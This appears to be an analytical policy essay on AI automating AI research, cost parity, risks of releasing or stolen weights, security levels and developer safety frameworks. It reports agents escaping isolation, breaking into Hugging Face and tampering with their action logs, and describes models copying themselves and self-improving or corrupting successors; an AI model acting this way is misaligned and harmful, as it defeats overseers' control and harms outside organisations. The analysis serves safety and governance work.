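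Good engineering but unacceptable research is what one would expect if AI systems acquired judgement last. But the study covered only two questions, and a system that succeeded half the time would fail both in one case out of four. The original authors may also be demanding judges, since they have already answered the question in their own way, and both companies have released stronger models since. The study is most useful as a warning about cost. If none of the results is acceptable, the agents' cost per acceptable result has no upper limit, however little they spend.

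### Why none of this measures cost parity

The evidence from Google and Anthropic differs a great deal on how much AI is speeding up research, but the evidence from both indicates that people are still necessary. A company can't tell from its rate of progress what its models could do without people.

Suppose two companies each have 1,000 researchers, and AI has doubled the pace of research at both. At the first, AI writes all the code but can't choose a sensible experiment. At the second, AI can do every part of the work but costs five times as much as a person, so the company uses it only where it is cheapest. If all the researchers resigned, the first company would stop making progress, while the second could spend its old payroll on AI and still do the work of 200 researchers. The two companies might have looked the same before the resignations, but to replace its researchers at the same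 cost, the first needs a more capable model and the second needs only for the price of AI to fall to a fifth.

Companies also seldom publish what AI research costs per useful result. They publish token prices and sometimes total spending, but a total is of little use without a count of the results it paid for. METR's NanoGPT experiment is a rare exception. It compared what people and agents spent on each percentage point of speed-up, but it covers only one well-defined problem.

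The evidence suggests that the systems of November 2026 were substantially accelerating research in at least one frontier company, and that none of the publicly known models had reached the comparable-cost threshold. How far below it they were is much less clear, because neither Google's assessment nor METR's includes a cost ratio, and Anthropic published no figure with its judgement about Mythos 5.2.

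### What a direct test would record

A direct test would give a human team and an automated team similar work, then compare what each achieved and spent. The human team should use its normal AI tools, since the threshold concerns Google's actual teams. The automated team should get the same goals, budget and access to past experiments, but not the human team's new results, which it could copy.

The illustrative team that spends $10 million a year on staff and $40 million on experiments would spend $12.5 million in three months, not counting the cost of its AI tools. The table shows an invented result for that quarter.

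| What the company records | Human team with AI tools | Automated team |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $2.5 million | none |
| AI tools or agents | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Experiments, including failed ones | $10 million | $13 million |
| People who rescued stuck projects | none | $0.3 million |
| Total | $13 million | $14.8 million |
| Improvements that worked on a larger model | 8 | 7 |
| Cost of each improvement | $1.6 million | $2.1 million |

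The automated team spent 14% more than the human team and found fewer improvements, so each improvement cost 30% more. Whether 30% counts as "approximately comparable" is debatable. But the automated team fails the test anyway, because the threshold requires full automation and people spent 600 hours, at $500 an hour, rescuing its projects. The company would have to run the test again without rescues and count any abandoned projects as failures.

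Managers should spend similar amounts of time on both teams. Help from other teams is harder to account for. If a neighbouring group notices a bug in the automated team's code, the repair doesn't appear in either budget. The company should log such corrections, because this help would disappear if it automated every team at once.

Reviewers shouldn't know which team produced the results, so that they judge them fairly. The company should also try each claimed improvement on a larger model and record how much computing power it saves there, because simply counting improvements would give a method that saves 1% the same weight as one that saves 30%.

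A three-month trial would be too short to detect moderate differences between the teams. Suppose 20% of the human team's ideas work and 10% of the automated team's do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual level of statistical significance, the company would need to test about 200 ideas from each team. That would take a year if each team tests 200 ideas a year, using $200,000 of computing power per idea. The human team would be doing its normal work, so the only extra expense would be roughly $50 million for the automated team. That is 0.25% of a $20 billion computing budget, and the company could use whatever the automated team discovered.

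Models are improving so quickly that the one being tested would be out of date by the end of a year-long trial. Faster agents could shorten the trial if they and the human team both had enough chips to run their experiments sooner. The company could also swap in newer models during the trial, but it would then be testing a series of models instead of one. If it recorded token counts as well as dollars, it could recalculate the cost when prices fall without repeating the trial.

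If "any" means every team, one clear failure is enough to show that a model is below the threshold. Google could start with the team whose work seems hardest to automate and test the others only if the model succeeds there. Showing that a model is above the threshold would take much longer.

METR's access to Anthropic's internal data shows that an outside evaluator could supervise such a test. McCandlish's reason for redacting METR's report would also apply less. A detailed account of how AI speeds up training could help competitors, but the ratio between the two costs and the number of times people had to step in would reveal very little about the methods.

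## Why releasing such a model would be risky

If a test showed that a model had reached the comparable-cost threshold, its developer would have to decide who else could use it. Google DeepMind worries that "unrestricted access" would let anyone with enough computing power quickly reach far stronger capabilities. A customer who pays for a service by the token has much more restricted access than someone with a copy of the weights.

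The argument has four premises:

1. Whoever gets the model also has enough computing power to run it and to test its ideas.
2. The model can improve AI outside the company that built it.
3. The improved systems can cause severe harm.
4. Companies, governments and the public can't prepare their defences in time.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a wider set of dangers from automated AI research. Malicious actors could develop dangerous AI more easily, and developers could come to depend on AI that subtly subverts their work. Progress could also become too fast for institutions to oversee, and large differences in automation could destabilise relations between countries or concentrate economic power. Google calls these risks abstract and uncertain, with no historical data, and hasn't tried to quantify them. Releasing the model would help malicious actors,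 but it might also reduce the differences in automation between countries and between companies.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold that is closer to the four premises. The paper came out of a two-day workshop and has authors at Western and Chinese institutions. AI agents cross the threshold if they can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities, for instance within a year, with little computing power and the help of at most a handful of people with generic technical skills. Capabilities are catastrophic if they are enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues are highly uncertain whether AI will ever cross the threshold. A model that replaced all of Google's capabilities teams could still improve too slowly, or need too many chips, to cross it.

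### Who has enough computing power

At cost parity, one researcher-equivalent takes about 57 chips. It costs $1 million a year, and a chip that rents for $2 an hour costs about $17,500 a year. The table assumes that whoever holds the model runs it on half their chips and uses the other half for experiments. Its chip counts are in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip.

| Chips | Rent per year | Researcher-equivalents at parity | Researcher-equivalents at $50,000 each |
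|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $17.5 million | 9 | 175 |
| 10,000 | $175 million | 88 | 1,750 |
| 100,000 | $1.75 billion | 880 | 17,500 |
| 1.2 million | $21 billion | 10,500 | 210,000 |

A criminal group with 1,000 chips would therefore gain the equivalent of nine researchers, too few to overtake other developers. A medium-sized AI company could obtain about 10,000 chips, since MiniMax's yearly R&D compute spending of $141 million would rent about 8,000 for a year. If the model's cost then fell to $50,000 per researcher-equivalent, even a group with 10,000 chips would have more researchers than the company in the earlier example, which had 1,000 researchers.

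The last row is roughly the amount of compute Anthropic used in December 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents that month, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Meta's frontier lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 600,000. These estimates are rough (Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million). Even so, any of these companies could use a rival's research model on a large scale.

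Together the five used about 6 million of the roughly 16 million chips that Epoch AI estimates were operating worldwide, which leaves nearly 10 million in use elsewhere. But a few companies own most of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had 71% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter.

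Someone who has the model can rent chips instead of owning them, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for almost all of theirs. But renting 100,000 chips requires a very large contract with one of a few suppliers, and the supplier can ask what the chips are for.

Some governments could get enough chips without renting them abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents. If the Chinese government pooled these chips, it would have nearly as many as Anthropic used. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. One estimate puts the number smuggled in 2024 at over 100,000, but Epoch AI doubts that smuggling adds up to millions.

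The need for computing power therefore protects against small criminal groups, at least at first, but not against rival companies or the largest states. This fits Google's remark that most of its scenarios involve well-resourced actors. Clymer and colleagues count anything up to 100 times what frontier developers use for training as "little" computing power, so a model could meet their definition and still be useful for this purpose only to the richest companies and states.

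### What a new holder would still lack

Someone who copies the weights doesn't automatically get the developer's code, training data, records of past experiments, or the software that divides a project among thousands of agents. Google DeepMind similarly expects the speed-up at its acceleration level to come more from "systems of models integrated with workflows" than from the model alone. It concludes that the weights matter less at that level and recommends weaker security than for the automation level.

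Google DeepMind makes no such allowance for the automation level and doesn't explain the difference. One likely reason is that an AI assistant depends on the company's people and tools, while a model that can replace an entire engineering team can write much of the missing software itself.

The lack of records would make research more expensive without preventing it. If a new holder repeats old failures and so needs 50% more experiments, the illustrative team's research would cost $70 million instead of $50 million. The model would no longer be at cost parity for this holder, but the holder would still have a research team it couldn't have hired.

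Large training runs are a harder obstacle. Someone with 10,000 chips who keeps half for experiments has 5,000 left for training. A run that takes 100,000 chips 100 days would take 5,000 chips about five and a half years, so they can't train the next frontier model until training becomes much more efficient. A tenfold improvement would shorten the run to under seven months.

A rival frontier company already has the data, software and people who can run huge numbers of chips, so it could use the model almost immediately. A government that stole the weights might need months or years to build up the rest. But as Clymer and colleagues point out, thieves would no longer need to assemble a talented workforce, which is the hardest input to buy. The second premise is therefore probably true for the best-equipped holders of the model and doubtful for the others.

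### Whether the results would be dangerous

Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The report also cites security analyses by AI companies which indicate that state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations. Models much stronger than these would presumably be more useful for both biological weapons development and cyber operations.

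Getting better at AI research may not make AI better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might improve rapidly at AI research while its other abilities improve at the usual pace. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to accelerate most in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, and less where experiments are slow or expensive. On that view, cyberattacks would improve sooner than biological weapons, because a computer can check whether a cyberattack works, but someone has to grow a pathogen to test it.

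Someone with the model could also direct its research at a particular harmful skill instead of waiting for models to improve in general. A joint report by American and British government institutes, which Clymer and colleagues quote, identifies a risk from AI agents that help develop "AI systems specialized to cause harm". This approach would probably work for cyberattacks, but it is less certain to work for weapons that someone has to build.

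### Whether defences would lag

Clymer and colleagues call the delay between new capabilities and the response to them "adaptation lag". In April 2025, when they wrote, the American and British institutes assessed models only before external release, so a model that improved rapidly inside a company could surprise governments. Governments would know even less about a model that a thief was improving in secret.

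MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People would still think and consult at their normal speed, so they would probably make worse decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a real example of slow procedure, in which a key American meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because the regulator has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. If AI progress were ten times as fast as now, a month's delay would span ten months of progress at today's pace.

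Defenders would have AI too. Google DeepMind expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the harm from a stolen model that is good at cyberattacks, so it sees no need to protect such models with its highest levels of security. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), Google's model has already helped defenders by finding a critical vulnerability that earlier frontier models had missed in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide. Google hasn't disclosed whether the vulnerability has been fixed.

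Defenders have to find a flaw and then get every hospital to install the correction, while an attacker needs only one hospital that hasn't. Whether defenders can keep up depends on how fast the holder's systems improve. Defenders have time to adapt if the software feedback loop takes years to produce much, but probably not if it takes months.

### Paid access, published weights and stolen weights

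How much control the developer keeps depends on how other people get the model.

| | Paid access through a service | Published weights | Stolen or self-copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | the developer | anyone with enough chips | the thief, or the model itself |
| Can the developer monitor its use? | yes | no | no, and it may not know about the theft |
| Can it limit use? | yes, by customer and by amount | only with a licence, which wrongdoers can ignore | no |
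| Can it withdraw the model? | yes, but not what customers have already made | no | no |
| Do defenders have it too? | if the developer accepts them | yes | perhaps not |

Google used these controls when it introduced Argon. Help Net Security reports that Google offered the model to trusted cyber defenders ahead of paying customers, and that the defenders would get a version without its cyber restrictions. Google says monitors watch the model's reasoning and actions and stop it when necessary. According to thezvi, Google looks for signs of intentional misuse after launch and acts against accounts.

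Cost parity makes large projects easier to notice. A customer who wants the equivalent of 100 researchers has to spend $100 million a year, and few developers would overlook that. Someone could split the project among 1,000 accounts that spend $100,000 each, but would then have to coordinate the work without revealing that the accounts are connected.

Distillation is much cheaper to hide. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude would have cost about $260,000 at $10 per million tokens. A model trained on short answers might not learn to run a long research project, but the developer can't rely on that. The developer also can't take back a training method that a customer discovered with the model's help. Paid access is the only one of these arrangements that a developer can even partly reverse.

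Publishing the weights removes these controls permanently, but it lets everyone see what the model can do and lets defenders study it. Theft may instead give a single government or criminal group a secret advantage.

The model could also steal itself. Clymer and colleagues describe agents that copy their own software onto the internet, acquire resources and keep improving, perhaps for months or years before they become extremely dangerous. High running costs would hinder such a copy. If it cost as much to run as a human researcher and sold its work at the same price, its income would only cover its own chips, leaving nothing for experiments. Once its running cost had fallen to a fifth of that, it could spend four-fifths of its income on improving itself. It could also avoid this limit by stealing money or computing power.

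### Why refusing dangerous requests does little

Developers train models to refuse certain requests and use other software to detect them. These safeguards can work when a request reveals a dangerous purpose, as a request for help with a nerve agent does. But someone who wants to build a dangerous AI system mostly asks for the same ordinary machine learning work as students and start-ups, such as finding out why a training run became unstable or making a program use less memory.

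Even a detector able to recognise bad intentions could raise mostly false alarms if few users had them. Suppose a million accounts use the model for machine learning and 100 of them belong to people building something dangerous. A detector that catches 90% of the dangerous accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 90 dangerous accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false.

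The developer could make the model refuse all machine learning work, but it would lose many legitimate customers, and safety researchers who train models would lose a useful tool. A more promising option is to limit who can use the model, how many agents they can run, and how long those agents can work unattended. Google DeepMind's suggested safeguards for its research levels include auditing, limits on what the model can do, and measures against large-scale misuse.

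Google DeepMind's first framework dealt only with misuse, and in 2024 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was puzzled about what misuse of a research model could mean. He found the lower of the framework's two machine learning levels, the one for acceleration, confusing, and asked whether the misuse was supposed to be that the model helped the wrong people do their research. He hoped Google would keep such a model to itself anyway, for ordinary business reasons, but thought this was an odd scenario to treat as a risk. He was not confused by the higher level, full automation, which he equated with the singularity, a point at which self-improving AI transforms the world beyond prediction.

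The puzzle is resolved if the danger lies in what the research produces. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, which Clymer and colleagues quote, refers to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". The word "misuse" doesn't describe this danger well, because a careless company with good intentions could do harm by building a system it couldn't control.

Mowshowitz's business reasons are also only a partial safeguard. They should stop a company from giving its best research tool to rivals for free, but a company short of money might sell access, and someone could still steal the model.

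### Spreading the means to make stronger models

Suppose a company releases a model that can only find certain kinds of software flaws. Attackers and defenders can both run it. Defenders fix the flaws it finds, and after a while it finds few new ones. The damage in the meantime may be severe, but the model's ability stays the same, so defenders know what they have to protect against.

The holders of a published research model would keep improving it. If they doubled their software efficiency every six months, the same chips could do 16 times as much after two years. Different holders would change the model in different ways, some of them in secret, and defenders would have to guess what the resulting systems could do.

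Tests before release are less informative for such a model because they measure only what it can do on the day of the test. A model might be below every critical level for biological weapons and cyberattacks and still help somebody train a successor that is above them. The developer would have to judge how far the model could improve itself in other people's hands, and the evidence on that is poor even for the developer's own research.

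Every published model makes it a little easier to build better ones, because people can train it further or use it to write code. But they still need capable researchers, who are scarce. A model that had reached the comparable-cost threshold would make building better models much easier, because it could do those researchers' work.

### The case for wider access

Keeping such a model inside one company would also be dangerous. The company in the earlier example could add 10,000 researcher-equivalents that none of its rivals had, and use them to increase its lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn of a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, and propose institutions and policies to keep frontier AI available to many parties, within and between countries. Clymer and colleagues worry about proliferation but accept that it could also spread the benefits of AI, reduce the concentration of power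 and strengthen defences against misuse.

A company that keeps its model secret becomes the main judge of whether the model is safe. METR's study of Anthropic shows how much the public has to take on trust even when an outside evaluator is involved. If independent researchers had the weights, they could examine the model's internal workings, repeat the developer's tests and look for signs that the model sabotages research. They could also use it on safety problems for which they can't hire enough people.

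Defenders need access too. The hospital vulnerability that Argon found shows that a better model can reveal dangers older ones miss. Far more organisations have software to protect than any one company could help. Many of them can't send confidential code or patient data to an outside service, but they could run published weights on their own computers.

These are good arguments for letting many people use the model, but most of them don't require publishing the weights. A developer can provide wide access through a service and place fewer restrictions on safety researchers and defenders than on ordinary customers, as Google does with Argon. But the developer chooses the customers, sets the prices and can close any account. Selling access does little to limit the concentration of power if customers depend on the seller's goodwill.

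Publishing the weights would spread power unevenly, because running the model takes chips, and publication wouldn't give anyone more of them. A company with 1.2 million chips could run 120 times as many researcher-equivalents as one with 10,000. The main beneficiaries would be the few other companies with enormous computing budgets, while a university or a small country would gain much less. Having several powerful companies is probably still safer than having a single dominant one, because they can compete with and check one another.

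### How much time withholding would buy

Withholding a model delays its dangers only briefly if someone else soon publishes one that is just as good. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that this happens in less than a year. Google DeepMind acknowledges that some precautions lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. If open models trailed the best private ones by four months, a company that withheld its model would give up the benefits of release and delay the same dangers by just that long.

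But the four-month gap may widen once research is automated. If the leading company's research becomes twice as fast and the open developers continue at the old pace, the gap grows from four to 16 months of progress within a year. The open developers could keep up if they automated their own research or copied the leader's abilities through distillation. Having fewer chips would make that harder for them, though, and a model that is four months behind on benchmarks may be further behind at running a whole research project.

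Delaying release by even four months could be valuable if AI progress were ten times as fast as it is today, since those months would contain more than three years of progress at today's pace. Defenders with early access could find and fix many flaws in that time. But the company with the model could also gain a lead of that size over everyone else, which would give it more power. Both effects would grow as research sped up.

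The argument for starting with a restricted service is that publishing a model's weights is permanent, while a company that withholds them can still publish them later. Clymer and colleagues are unsure whether proliferation would help attackers or defenders more, but once models can rapidly improve to the point of causing extreme catastrophes, they recommend caution until there is evidence that society can withstand the attacks. That seems right for weights, but the company's own use of the model also calls for caution. The company can use the months before wider release to help others fix their software or to train a stronger successor, and competition will push it towards training the successor.

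## What safeguards are proposed before use or release

Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind develops safeguards for a model above the comparable-cost threshold, estimates how much risk remains, and supports that estimate with a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the deployment is acceptably safe. An internal body then has to accept the remaining risk before Google can release the model or put it to high-risk use inside the company.

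The framework's glossary lists building the company's security infrastructure and automating ML R&D as examples of high-risk internal use. The review therefore covers automating ML R&D, the work that defines the threshold. Google DeepMind is less strict about models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, requiring deployment safeguards for them only before external release.

A safety case for an automated research team might argue that the agents can't start a training run without leaving a record, that reviewers found 95 of 100 bugs planted to test them, and that earlier versions of the model rarely hid their mistakes. Someone then has to decide whether missing five bugs is acceptable, and Google DeepMind's framework assigns that decision to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, written by a GovAI researcher, objects that Google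 doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

The timing of the assessment is another weakness. Google DeepMind commits to a full assessment of a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before its first external deployment. It also manages risk during development "as appropriate" and sets alert thresholds meant to give early warning. But a model Google never planned to release would have no fixed date for the full assessment.

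### Security levels and the attackers they should stop

Google DeepMind recommends "Security level 4" for a model above the comparable-cost threshold. RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation, defined this as one of five security levels for model weights, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the level below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Where Google DeepMind recommends it |
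|---|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs | |
| 2 | professional criminals looking for easy targets | weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, with extra measures ("2+") |
| 3 | organised crime groups and insiders | ML R&D acceleration |
| 4 | standard operations by leading state cyber agencies | ML R&D automation |
| 5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | |

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest security level at which attackers could plausibly use the method it protects against. Eight methods are probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a company that moves from level 3 to level 4 has to defend against new kinds of attack.

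In Google DeepMind's version, security level 3 includes measures to stop anyone from accessing the weights alone. Level 4 adds isolation of the weights, better data centre security and fewer points where an attacker could get in. The acceleration capability level needs only security level 3 because Google DeepMind expects stolen weights to be less useful without its workflows, while stricter security would slow its own researchers just as much.

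Level 4 may be too low for the automation level. If a model can replace whole research teams, a government would have good reason to make stealing it a top priority, and RAND designed level 5 for that case. RAND also found that experts disagreed more about what states can do than about what criminals can do, and it warns that its estimates may be too low because states' attacks often stay secret. The usual objection to stricter security is weaker for a model used only by the company's own staff, because it rests on the need to keep a commercial model online, which limits how far a company can isolate it.

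Companies may be some way from even level 4. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier companies were just finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. No company publishes enough to confirm this.

Protecting the weights also leaves much of an automated research team's output unprotected. Its discoveries are methods, which end up in code, documents and conversations. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that people can sometimes pass on such insights in a brief conversation, and proposes a separate set of five levels for protecting them. If a model finds a way to train at a tenth of the cost, a rival could benefit from a stolen description of the method without having the model.

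### What the exceptions permit

Several exceptions in the framework matter more than the level number. Further development doesn't require deployment safeguards, so Google could keep training a model it already knew was above the threshold. Google has a sensible reason to want this, because training a model to behave better is itself development, and safeguards can't be tested on a model that doesn't exist yet. Security requirements still apply during development.

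The exception for further development is harder to defend when a model develops its successor. Google has to review the agents that design the successor because they are a high-risk internal deployment. Training the successor counts as further development, so the successor needs no deployment review of its own until Google uses or releases it. If it is much more capable than the agents, their safety case will provide little evidence about how it behaves.

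Google may also accept security below level 4 if it judges that adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. If every rival used level 2, Google could too. A company might want this exception because strict security is expensive and slows its research, while a thief can still steal the same capability from a rival.

The strength of that reason depends on how many companies have such a model. Suppose thieves have a 10% chance a year of stealing it from a company with ordinary security and a 1% chance from one with much better security, and that these chances are independent across companies.

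| Companies with a similar model | All have ordinary security | Only Google improves | All improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 11% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 35% | 5% |

If a thief has two companies to target, Google can almost halve the chance of a theft by strengthening only its own security. With five, it can reduce the chance much less, and not at all if the thief picks the weakest target. This is why Google DeepMind says the whole frontier AI field must adopt level 4 security. But when the first company crosses the threshold, no other company would have comparable capabilities, so matching others would be a poor reason for it to accept weaker security.

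Google can also set the security level aside if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. A company might publish because open models attract developers and help defenders and independent researchers. However, publication is also an external deployment, so Google would still need a safety case for it. Google DeepMind acknowledges that people who have the weights may be able to remove the safeguards, which would make that case difficult to write. The exception is therefore probably narrower than it looks.

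### Risks from a model that nobody else can use

Keeping a model private stops outsiders from running it, but the software feedback loop can continue inside the company, which needs only its own chips and agents to use each model to build a stronger one. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they may lose the opportunity and expertise to notice problems. An untrustworthy model could also corrupt the training of its successors.

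Two incidents in July 2026 show that internal use can go wrong. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI found new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. A safety case based on those tests would have missed them too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended access and used the failures to write new tests.

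The other incident harmed an outside company. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 internal OpenAI agents, which were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation, coordinated through an improvised message board. The agents got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Restricting release gives little protection against agents that can do this.

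Secrecy creates a political risk as well, because governments and rivals can't respond to a lead they don't know about.

### The four "bare minimum" safeguards

Clymer and colleagues propose four safeguards, two of them for when AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering. A company reaches this point when it would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers.

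This threshold is much lower than full automation, and Anthropic may already have reached it. By METR's central figures for October 2026, Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace with AI and would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without it. Giving up AI would therefore have reduced its progress by 40%. Laying off half the researchers would reduce progress by 50% if progress is proportional to their number, but by only 29% if λ, the exponent for parallel work, is 0.5. METR's figures are too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has reached the threshold, but the first two safeguards are relevant now.

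The first safeguard is that people at the company should thoroughly understand how it trains its models, tests them and establishes that they are safe, even when agents do most of the work. Clymer and colleagues don't want developers to rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust the AI. These requirements would limit how much a company saves by automating. If agents make ten times as many changes to training, the people responsible for safety have ten times as much to understand, unless they can identify the changes that matter.

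The second is that the company should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run. A company that runs thousands of experiments a day could easily overlook such a run. It should also have a plan for restricting the agents and, if necessary, shutting them down.

Clymer and colleagues recommend having the other two in place before AI can dramatically accelerate progress towards catastrophic capabilities. One is that the company quickly tells its home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that AI-accelerated research creates, including risks from models it uses only internally. Governments could support this by continuously testing internal models and interviewing technical staff, and might need new legal powers to intervene quickly. Google DeepMind's commitment is weaker because it only "aims" to inform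 governments, and only when a model above a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, so it need not report a model whose risks it considers well controlled.

The last safeguard is security strong enough to stop very well-resourced attackers, insiders and the AI systems themselves from stealing the company's critical software. Clymer and colleagues say that defending against the most capable attackers would take years. They also estimate that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, so a company that started when they published the paper in April 2025 would not be ready until spring 2027 or later.

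Clymer and colleagues call their two thresholds communication tools, and no company has to follow them. The paper is valuable mainly because researchers from China and the West agreed on it, and because two of its safeguards apply before any company would claim to have fully automated its research.

### Visibility, limits on pace and preparation

Chan and colleagues address governments instead of companies. They first want policymakers to find out what is happening inside companies, which use new models internally before anyone else sees them. Governments could require companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, how much of the research AI does, and how fast models improve. Companies could also report how they decide to expand internal use, who oversees the agents and what has gone wrong.

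Companies' own reports may not be enough, so Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders could test models before internal deployment or work inside the companies. The United States already has comparable arrangements for nuclear plants and banks. An embedded inspector could see which teams still needed people, which no one can learn from a published benchmark. OpenAI accepts at least part of the argument. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* quotes the company as believing that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems drive research inside frontier companies.

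The second group of proposals would mainly limit how fast a company could expand automated research. A government could require adequate safety measures before further development, or cap how much capabilities increase over a given period. It could also prepare ways to pause particular research in data centres and to verify that companies and countries keep to any agreement on pace. To reduce the risk of conflict, countries could share information about incidents and rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games.

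A cap on capability growth, such as 20% in six months, would depend on measurements that don't exist yet. Rules based on safeguards are easier to apply because an inspector can check whether a monitoring system is working without measuring intelligence. Chan and colleagues also see a danger in the power to slow research, since a government could use it to hold back every company except its favourite. They weigh that danger, and the harm from delayed benefits, against the risks of an unchecked intelligence explosion.

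Under the third group of proposals, governments would prepare by writing emergency plans, improving defences such as medical countermeasures against biological attacks, and making safe use of AI in their own decisions. Safeguards against the abuse of government AI can take years to establish, so officials who waited for clear evidence of an intelligence explosion would probably start too late. Most of these preparations would also be useful if AI progress stayed at its present pace, which makes them easier to justify than limits on research.

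### What OpenAI and Anthropic commit to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. This makes it stricter at that stage than Google DeepMind's framework. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the April 2025 version, says the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

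That version also weakened OpenAI's commitments. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause resembles Google DeepMind's exception for matching other companies' security, and under either policy one company's weak safeguards could lead others to weaken theirs.

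OpenAI tightened its rules for internal research after the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation of research systems and wider monitoring. The company had mainly monitored the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest, but in August 2026 it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. It also paused some training for two weeks and began to require more evidence of good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI made these changes because it believes that developing and testing models internally becomes more dangerous as their capabilities grow.

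The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers, though the figure varies a lot between uses. For the company in the earlier example, which spends $10 billion a year running automated researchers, monitoring would add $2 billion. It would have less effect on whether a model meets the comparable-cost threshold. If a model costs $10 million a year to run, the same as a team's staff, monitoring would raise that to $12 million. With $40 million of experiments on both sides, the total would rise by only 4%, from $50 million to $52 million, so a monitored model could still cost about as much as people.

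By November 2026, OpenAI had separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. For internal deployment, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists alignment tests and close monitoring of behaviour. These address internal use more clearly than the High level's rule about deployment does. But OpenAI adopted its strictest security rules in response to Astra's hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at research and mediocre at hacking might not have prompted them.

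OpenAI proposed shared standards later that month in *People must remain in control of the future*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, explains that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set capability limit. OpenAI argues that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other companies had comparable standards. Shared rules would remove the disadvantage of being cautious. But OpenAI didn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play, so the proposal isn't yet binding on any company.

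Anthropic's commitments rely more on publishing its assessments. The GovAI review credits it with promising regular Risk Reports and, under certain conditions, external review of them, neither of which Google DeepMind has matched. METR's reviews show that outside review can be useful, since they revealed how close Anthropic's private figures were to the threshold, but also limited, since Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, and that the company said the delay was unrelated to any security incident. The delay is evidence that Anthropic was willing to slow down once, but it was voluntary and does not oblige the company to do so again.

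Google DeepMind's latest revision mostly strengthened its framework. Version 3.1 raised the recommended security for misuse from level 2 to level 2+. It also added a lower level for models that might evade basic oversight and significantly undermine human control. A model at that level needs periodic risk assessments that account for high-risk internal use, so Google may have to examine an automated researcher before it reaches the comparable-cost threshold.

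### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the law requires AI developers to disclose some information about their internal use of models, but they don't need permission for that use. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the most disclosure. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models and regularly send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's emergency services office. They do not have to report what share of their research AI performs or how much faster that research has become.

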